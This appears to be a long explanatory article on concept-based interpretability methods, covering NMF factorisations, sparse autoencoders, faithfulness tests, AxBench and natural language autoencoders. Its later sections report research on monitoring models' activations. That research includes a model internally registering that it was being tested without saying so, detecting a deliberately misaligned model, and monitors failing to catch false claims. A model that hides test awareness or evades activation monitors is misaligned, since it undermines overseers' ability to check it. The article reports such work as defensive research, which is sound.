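ICE factors the activations at each position in a picture, so it can show where a concept appears. CRAFT, a later method by Fel and others, also uses NMF but averages the activations over all positions first, so its concepts don't depend on location. The "Recursive" in its full name, Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization, refers to a further step that returns to an earlier layer and splits a concept into more specific ones.

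Fel and colleagues compared the three factorisations on the last layer before the output of three image networks, using ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for ResNet50, a widely used classifier. Instability measures how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the pictures.

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Coefficients equal to zero | Instability |
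|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| *k*-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

NMF is not the best in any column, but Fel and colleagues recommend it as a compromise. It reconstructs almost as well as PCA, allows mixtures, and gives much more stable directions. Every method leaves out a lot, and even PCA's error is more than half the size of the activations.

A direction can also be useful for reconstruction without affecting the prediction, as a direction for grass might be in photographs of St Bernards. Each method therefore needs a second step to score each concept's importance. ACE and ICE use TCAV. CRAFT multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network on them, and calculates how much of the variation in the class score is due to each concept, including its interactions with the others.

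Importance is easier to calculate in the last layer before the output, where the class score is a fixed weighted sum of the activations. Suppose the weights for some species are (1, 1, −0.5). Each unit of the stripes direction adds 2 + 1 = 3 to the score, and each unit of the leaves direction adds 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Crop 3 gets 2 × 3 − 0.5 = 5.5, the same score as applying the weights directly to its activations. Fel and colleagues also found that this layer gave the best concepts by most of their measures.

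These scores can be computed for each photograph as well as for the whole class, which helps to explain mistakes. In Fel and colleagues' analysis of lemons, peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images, and the network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel. When "a pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important concept, the network was right only 40% of the time.

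### Sparse autoencoders

ACE, ICE and CRAFT extract concepts for one class at a time. A language model has no such classes, and it deals with far more concepts than any single layer has neurons. Researchers often found that individual neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several things with no obvious connection. A well-known example in the image network InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

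The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts, each as a different combination of activations. The overlap can cause confusion, because the activations for "dog" and "heart" together might add up to something close to those for "apple". This rarely matters if only a few concepts are present at a time.

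A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover such overlapping directions. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations *a* into coefficients *u*, and the decoder adds up the directions in those amounts to rebuild the activations:

*u* = ReLU(*aE* + *b*)

*â* = *uD* + *c*

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, *E* and *D* are matrices of weights, and *b* and *c* are constants. The rows of *D* are the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than there are neurons. Training adjusts all the weights, over a very large number of examples, to reduce

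‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σⱼ *u*ⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total size of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight.

For the four bird crops, an encoder could calculate the stripes coefficient as half of the first neuron's activation and the leaves coefficient as a third of the last neuron's. This reproduces the coefficients in the table, but the penalty lowers them. With λ = 1 and the directions held fixed, the best stripes coefficient for crop 1 is 0.9 instead of 1, because the change adds 0.05 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.1. Training usually keeps the directions at a fixed length, because longer directions would allow smaller coefficients with the same reconstruction. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest coefficients for each input.

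In the framework of Fel and colleagues, an SAE is dictionary learning with two requirements: a neural network, the encoder, has to compute *U*, and each row of *U* may have only a few non-zero entries. The encoder produces coefficients for a new input in one step, whereas NMF has to solve a new optimisation problem. Ordinary probes have usually detected labelled concepts better than SAEs have, so the main reason to use SAEs is to find concepts that nobody has labelled.

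### Completeness

A list of plausible concepts may omit most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define completeness as the extent to which the concepts alone are enough to recover the model's predictions. They reduce each input to its concept scores, train a function *g* to turn those scores back into activations, and run the rest of the original network on the result. The completeness score is

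η = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

using the best *g* they can find. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the concepts alone give 74%, then η = (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8.

Unlike reconstruction error, completeness depends only on what affects the network's answer. If the network identifies a species only by its stripes, a dictionary with no concept for leaves can be complete and still reconstruct the activations badly. In a rougher test of the same kind, a network shown only the image segments from ACE's five most important concepts regained roughly 80% of its original accuracy.

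A high completeness score is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Any 500 independent directions in a 500-neuron layer contain all the information in the activations, so even a random set gets a score of 1. The function *g* can also use information in the concept scores that is unrelated to how a person would describe the concepts. Completeness therefore works best as a check on a short list of concepts that people already understand.

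### Meaning comes last

Like other bottom-up methods, these methods return numbered directions without names. They always return some directions, so the risk is that no word describes a given direction, or that one does only loosely.

People usually name a direction by looking at the inputs with the largest coefficients. Ghorbani and colleagues tested how well people agree on names chosen this way. They showed 30 people four segments from one ACE concept beside four random segments, and asked them to choose the more meaningful set and describe it in one word. People chose the real concept 95.6% of the time. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" while 8 wrote "face" or "head", and the correct explanation depends on which of these the network detects.

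An SAE with tens of thousands of directions has too many to name by hand, so researchers use language models to name them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed the standard procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. A language model reads passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of the neuron. A model then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the description's score depends on how well the predictions match the actual activations. The same procedure works for SAE directions.

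Newer systems let the describing model run experiments. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even an overly broad description would rule out most random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

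A description of what activates a neuron can also miss how the neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An existing automatic description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

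### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

When we name directions, we assume that the algorithm has found the right ones, but often more than one set fits the activations equally well. In the bird example, crop 1 shows stripes without leaves and crop 2 shows leaves without stripes. Without those two crops, the remaining rows, (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6), could serve as the dictionary. Each crop would have a coefficient of 1 for its own direction and 0 for the other, no values would be negative, and the reconstruction would be perfect. But both directions would mix stripes with leaves, and nothing in the activations would show that this dictionary was worse.

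*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* gives a geometric picture of this. A dictionary's cone is the set of activations that non-negative amounts of its directions can produce. Only one cone with two non-negative directions contains all four crops. Crops 3 and 4 alone span a narrower wedge, which many different cones contain. If negative numbers are allowed, even more dictionaries fit, because *UD* = (*UR*⁻¹)(*RD*) for any invertible matrix *R*, so *RD* is another dictionary with the same product.

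Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general result. If several independent factors, such as colour and shape, generate the data, there are always infinitely many ways to mix every factor with every other without changing the data's distribution. For example, if two independent factors follow the same bell curve, their sum and difference are also independent and bell-shaped. Without labels or further assumptions, no algorithm can tell from the data whether the true factors are the original pair or the mixed one. The team also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and training settings often mattered more than the choice of method. They studied models that learn factors from raw data, but the argument also applies to activations.

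In *When Are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) asked which assumptions are enough to recover concepts without labels. If the concepts vary independently and don't follow bell curves, a classical technique called independent component analysis can recover them, apart from their order and scale. Real concepts are often correlated, as stripes and leaves would be in photographs of a striped bird that lives in trees. For such cases, the team instead made assumptions about how concepts affect an image, for example that each one changes different pixels. Methods based on these assumptions matched the true concepts up to 29% better than competing methods. The conditions are strict, and a user can't easily check whether they hold for an ordinary set of photographs.

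In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 directions, trained on part of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the directions were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful decomposition of the activations, not a full list of the features the model uses.

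Stability has improved somewhat since then. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. This keeps directions from drifting into regions without data and makes the dictionaries considerably more stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) chose the design of a TopK SAE carefully and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched directions from different runs. People can't rely on an unstable explanation, but stability doesn't make the directions correct. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, the most stable method was *k*-means, which can't represent two concepts in one image.

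### The dispute over single neurons

If the dictionary *D* is the identity matrix, each direction is a single neuron and *U* equals *A*. This dictionary needs no training and doesn't change with the seed. It had seemed hopeless for language models because of polysemantic neurons, but in October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on it too early.

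Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented the neuron for cats and cars as an example of polysemanticity. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable, but when Cammarata retrained the network with modern architectural improvements and the same size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

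For language models, he draws on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, using an SAE unnecessarily makes researchers study an approximation of the network instead of the network itself.

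Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

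Whether a unit is polysemantic depends largely on what counts as one concept. Fong and Vedaldi's unit for the torsos of sheep, horses and cows is polysemantic if those are three concepts, but not if "torso of a hoofed animal" is one. Cammarata admits that his percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and he thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. That is a reasonable position for someone who wants to understand a network's structure, but it is less helpful to a user who needs to know whether a neuron responded to a sheep or a cow.

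The essay contrasts its 90% with a figure of about 1.7% from the 2023 project by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, cautions that the two are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and used a different measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Because the network was the same, the increase from 1.7% must come entirely from better tools and a more generous standard, though it isn't clear in what proportion.

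Other research supports part of his case. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a language model's MLP layers are as sparse a basis as SAE directions. These layers alternate with the layers that pass information between words. When Tigges and colleagues, in the essay's technical companion paper, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have only one important function or one that far outweighs the rest, although they grant that some are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

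*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in error. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token (a word or piece of a word) rose about twentyfold. A full account of a single prediction therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it is easy to describe.

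Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times, that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without being sure that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts gives some support to both sides. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

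## Checking explanations of a trained network

A probe that detects stripes perfectly shows that a network's activations contain information about stripes, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer of a bird classifier has two neurons, one that responds only to beak shape and one that responds only to stripes, and the later layers give the stripes neuron a weight of zero. A probe on this layer would find every striped bird, but changing a bird's stripes would never change the predicted species. The main objection to post-hoc concept methods is that they can decode information the network doesn't use. This objection applies to unsupervised methods too.

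The objection only partly applies to TCAV, because a direction that has no effect on the later layers gets a sensitivity of zero. But if most of the striped things in the example pictures were among leaves, the concept activation vector may point partly towards leaves. The measured sensitivity to stripes would then partly be a sensitivity to leaves.

More direct tests change the concept in the input, change it in the activations, or check how well an explanation reproduces the network's output. All of them measure how faithfully an explanation reflects the network's computation, but they don't establish whether "striped" is the right name for the concept.

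### Editing the input

Goyal, Feder and colleagues proposed the causal concept effect in 2019. It is the average change in a classifier's output when someone adds a concept to the input and leaves everything else alone:

CaCE = E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the output, such as the probability of a species, and E is an average over inputs. The "do" means that someone set the concept by hand instead of selecting inputs that already had it.

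When concepts occur together, comparing images with and without a concept can misstate that concept's effect on the classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a species an average probability of 0.8 in photographs of striped birds and 0.3 in photographs of plain ones. If the striped birds are more often in trees, the difference of 0.5 may include the effect of leaves. Suppose also that editing the stripes out of the first set, with the background unchanged, lowers its average only to 0.7. The stripes then account for 0.1 in those photographs, and most of the original difference comes from something else.

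Editing stripes out of a photograph without changing anything else is hard. Goyal and colleagues used a generative network to produce the edited pictures, so any error in its edits can distort the measured effect. Text is easier because people can rewrite it. For CEBaB, a benchmark from 2022, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues took about 2,300 restaurant reviews and asked people to change one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). The edits brought the collection to about 15,000 reviews.

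If a classifier's predicted rating falls from 4.1 stars to 2.6 when an editor changes a review to say the food was bad, the effect of that edit is −1.5. An explanation method has to estimate this number without running the classifier on the edited review, and a method that estimates −0.5 is wrong by one star. CEBaB therefore provides a correct answer to compare concept explanations with, which they usually lack. It covers only four concepts in one kind of text, and it relies on the editors not accidentally changing anything else.

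For images, masking the region that shows a concept is a less demanding substitute. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) applied this to medical images and measured how closely changes in a concept's score followed the masking. Explanations from a segmentation model did better for lesions in several datasets, while those from a vision-language model were particularly consistent for vessels. This test shows whether the concept's score depends on the right part of the image, but not whether a diagnosis depends on the concept.

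### Editing the activations

Editing the input can show that stripes affect a prediction, but not that a particular direction in the activations carries the effect. To test a direction *v* of length 1, a researcher can erase it from the activations *h*, or amplify it by some amount α, and run the rest of the network on the result:

erase: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

amplify: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) defines a concept's faithfulness as the change in the network's output when the concept is removed completely or, as in TCAV, when a tiny amount of it is added.

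The earlier TCAV example had a "striped" direction of (0.8, 0.6) and a striped picture with activations (7, 3). Their dot product is 7.4, so erasing the direction subtracts 7.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5.92, 4.44) and leaves (1.08, −1.44). The picture now scores zero for stripes. But many layers set negative activations to zero, so they would never produce −1.44. The later layers' training didn't include activations like these, so their response may mean little.

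Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, regard this as a general weakness of tests that delete concepts. They also object that it is unclear how to delete a concept. ACE's test paints the relevant pixels grey, CRAFT's sets the concept's coefficient to zero, and others fill the gap with plausible pixels. Any of these may leave part of the concept in place or damage other concepts. An unchanged output is also ambiguous, since the network may represent stripes in a second direction that the edit didn't touch.

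### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja's own test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the network and its input unchanged. A concept explanation typically tells the user how much of each concept is present and how important each one is. If the explanation is faithful, those numbers should be enough to work out the network's output. SURF combines them in the simplest way, as a weighted sum for each class *i*:

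*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ *c*ᵢₖ

Here *c*ᵢₖ is the amount of concept *k* and αᵢₖ is its importance. In the earlier bird-crop example, the importances were 3 for stripes and −0.5 for leaves, and crop 3 contained 2 units of stripes and 1 of leaves. The sum is 5.5, the network's actual score, so the explanation would pass for that species.

SURF then compares the sums with the network's scores for every class. One of its two measures converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the total absolute difference between them, so the error is at most 1. If the network gives 90% to "sparrow" and 10% to "finch", while the explanation implies 70% and 30%, the error is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

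Before using SURF on real methods, Kumar and Ahuja checked it against two older measures. They took a ResNet-50 that classifies 101 kinds of object and built an explanation that had to be perfect, because it consisted of the last layer's own weights. They made a second explanation by replacing the importances with random numbers, and a third by randomizing the directions too. Only SURF ranked the three correctly. ICE's measure gave a perfect score even with random importances, because it doesn't use them. The completeness measure of Yeh, Kim and colleagues did worse. It rebuilds the activations with a function that has about a million trained parameters, and in one version the resulting predictions matched the original ones for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the fully random one.

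The main comparison covered seven unsupervised methods, with five concepts per class. MCD and HU-MCD represent a concept by several directions, and CDISCO finds directions with a technique related to PCA.

| Method | SURF probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
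| Completeness-based method (Yeh, Kim and colleagues) | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The last column shows why some of these methods had looked faithful. HU-MCD's explanations nearly always led to the right class, but they misplaced 38% of the probability on average. The methods also differed on the other tasks. In predicting attributes of celebrity faces, MCD was right 96.6% of the time and the SAE 81.9%, while CDISCO and the completeness-based method were right about half the time. In estimating people's ages, the SAE's explanations differed from the network's answer by 3.7 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

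Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but this conclusion depends on treating importances as weights. CRAFT's importances are shares of the variation in a class score, so there is little reason to expect them to add up to the score. A poor result for CRAFT may therefore reflect a problem with its importance numbers more than with its directions. Users tend to read such numbers as contributions, though, so the numbers can still mislead them.

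Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and they soon levelled off. SURF works only on a network's final layer, where the class score is a weighted sum, whereas most work on language models concerns earlier layers.

### Supervised and unsupervised methods on the same tasks

In language models, people can also check a concept's direction by using it. If a method has found the right direction, that direction should detect the concept in new text, and amplifying it, which is called steering, should make the model write about the concept.

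*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both tasks, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B, open models from Google, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE directions, so each had an SAE direction that supposedly matched it. The supervised methods learned from 144 short texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. Language models wrote these texts, so they cost very little.

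The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any rating of zero makes the overall score zero.

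| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, direction chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, direction chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. Prompting means asking a model whether the concept is present, or telling it to include the concept. Prompting steered best by a wide margin, although Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions.

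The linear probe and difference-in-means detected concepts equally well, but the probe's directions were much worse for steering. A probe is trained only to find a direction that separates the two groups of texts, and that direction may have little effect on what the model writes. A direction that detects a concept very well can therefore be poor for steering, even when another direction for the same concept steers better.

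Detection scores also depend heavily on the texts. A classifier that used only word counts, not Gemma's activations, reached 0.914, so a detection score of 0.94 is weak evidence about Gemma. Wu and colleagues attribute the classifier's success to statistical quirks in text written by language models.

The two SAE rows suggest that bad descriptions caused much of the SAEs' poor detection. When the researchers used the labelled texts to pick the best SAE direction for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results partly reflect the automatic descriptions, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

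In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did not use the descriptions in their main comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B, then repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 SAE directions whose coefficients differed most between the two answers. The competing methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, used the activations directly.

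Their comparison imitates someone who chooses a method for each task by its results on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then from a set that also includes SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe had the best validation results in 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. If the researchers had instead tried many SAEs and kept whichever did best on the test data, the SAEs could have appeared to win by luck.

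SAEs gave no average advantage when training data were poor, although in theory they were more likely to help there because a small set of meaningful directions might keep a probe from learning noise. The team tested this by cutting the training examples to as few as 2, making one answer as rare as 5%, and mislabeling up to half the examples. On eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

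The descriptions of the directions helped to diagnose the probes, even though the probes were no better than the alternatives. For example, a faulty probe for the phrase "living room" used a direction for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant direction improved the score on changed texts by 0.024. A similar cut improved the score on another task by 0.052.

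In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested probes on prompts of a different kind from the training prompts, and SAEs did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and needed little compute. As a result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The change was notable because Google DeepMind's own collection, Gemma Scope, had supplied the SAEs for both AxBench and the Gemma part of the probing study.

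### Finding what nobody labelled

The usual reply is that these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. Detection and steering start from a concept that someone has already specified, while SAEs are meant to find concepts that nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, and think the distinction explains why some studies of SAEs succeed and others fail. Wu and colleagues accept part of this argument, since their supervised methods require the concepts to be specified in advance.

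Some of the best evidence for the usefulness of SAEs comes from using them to study data. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on numerical representations of texts, selected the directions that predicted an outcome, such as which headline attracts more clicks, and had a language model describe them. On real datasets, this produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as recent methods that relied on language models alone, with far less computation. This supports SAEs as a source of ideas, because each description can be tested on new texts. It is less relevant to explaining a network, which requires identifying what the network itself uses.

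Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on discovery tasks. SAEs initially looked useful for finding misleading correlations and mistakes in datasets, but simpler methods produced similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team describes this as a recurring pattern, with promising SAE results disappearing whenever they worked hard on the alternative.

A discovery method should also find concepts that are really there. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on artificial activations whose true directions were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those directions, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. SAEs may do better on real activations, but the result fits the earlier finding that many dictionaries can reconstruct the same data.

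*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reverses part of the steering result. Jørgensen and Hansen named SAE directions using labelled data instead of a language model's descriptions. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and matched each direction to the user-chosen tag, such as "baseball", that best fitted the posts on which it was active. They kept the 50 best pairs for each forum and tuned the steering strength for each one.

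On several forums, the SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra weights, had scored about 0.6 there on Gemma-2-9B, while the SAEs had scored less than 0.2. Prompting still did better. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers skipped the step that selected directions for their effect on the output, so directions that matched a tag usually also influenced the model's writing about it.

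This is a fair correction to AxBench, but the two setups differ. AxBench assigned the concepts first, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the tags that had a good match among the SAE directions. Their prompts also worked better than AxBench's, perhaps because "baseball" is an easier instruction to follow than many automatically generated descriptions. More importantly, their method needs labels, and avoiding labels is the main reason for using an SAE. The SAE still provides a useful set of candidate directions for a supervised search.

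The evidence favours a supervised method when the researcher already knows the concept and can obtain a hundred or so examples of it. An SAE makes more sense when nobody yet knows what to look for. After using one to find a candidate concept, the researcher can collect examples and use the tests above to check whether the network depends on it.

### Translating activations into text

A newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), replaces an SAE's numbered directions with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and turns it back into a vector,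 AR(*z*). Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can directly check whether a description of it is right. The second copy is therefore needed to check the description indirectly. A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must at least contain a lot of information about the activation.

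NLAs belong in the post-hoc, unlabelled cell of the grid because the network under study stays unchanged and nobody labels activations with concepts. The fit is imperfect because, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the researchers first trained both parts on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. They did this because training was unstable when both parts started as exact copies. The meanings come from a language model's existing command of English, while the link to the activations comes mostly from reconstruction. A related approach, described in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), belongs in the post-hoc, labelled cell. Researchers train a model to answer specific questions about activations, using questions whose answers they can check in the original text.

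Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. They also helped researchers find training data that had made an early version answer English questions in other languages. The team supported these case studies with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with NLAs did better than the baselines at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These results are practical evidence for discovery without concept labels. Researchers have had difficulty getting this kind of evidence from SAEs.

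But the descriptions also contain false statements. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that the rate of verifiably false claims about the input doesn't fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour during training but also included more unsupported details. The training target allows this because it rewards a description when the right activation can be reconstructed from it, whether or not each claim in it is true.

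*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model would score the true account of an activation above other accounts. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four false claims, it scored higher in only 56% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. A reader can therefore be confident that a description belongs to the right conversation but still be unable to trust a particular sentence in it.

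*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a misleading hint had influenced a model, and catch a model that had made something up without saying so. Every test score rose early in training, but some could fall with extended training. The changes that improved results included giving the NLA activations from several layers and positions, and together they also reduced false claims. Chen proposes training on the whole range of activations that could fit a description, instead of one. On three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported details.

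Even a perfectly accurate description would cover only what the activations contain, so the original objection still applies. The Jacobian lens comes closer to showing what the network uses, because it uses gradients to read concepts from a middle layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding groups that gave poor readings. The new version also needs no concept labels, and in their tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

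Two large interpretability teams have changed their priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar shift at Anthropic, from breaking networks down into components to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it riskier to monitor only what they write. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

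## Training a network to predict labelled concepts first

Post-hoc methods can't easily show that a network uses a concept. This is easier to test in a concept bottleneck model because the part that chooses the answer receives only the concept scores. A user can change one score and recompute the answer.

Koh and colleagues trace the idea to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and identifying animals, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. They contributed a simple way to turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, by giving one layer exactly one neuron per concept and penalising the network during training when those neurons disagree with the concept labels. The trained model needs no concept labels for new inputs, because it predicts the concepts itself.

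### Two losses, three ways to train

The model consists of two functions. The first turns an input *x* into *k* concept scores, and the second turns the scores into a prediction:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*)

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Here *g* covers both the encoder and the concept scoring, which Knab and colleagues write as separate functions.

Each training example has an input *x*, its concept labels *c* and the correct answer *y*. The concept loss *L*_C measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, and the task loss *L*_Y measures how far the prediction is from the answer. A common loss for a yes-or-no concept is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If a bird's beak is hooked, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

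Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to the answers with the true concept labels as its input. *f* receives predicted scores only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits *g* first and then trains *f* on the scores that *g* predicts, so *f* can adapt to typical mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise *L*_Y + λ Σⱼ *L*_Cⱼ, where the sum covers all the concepts.

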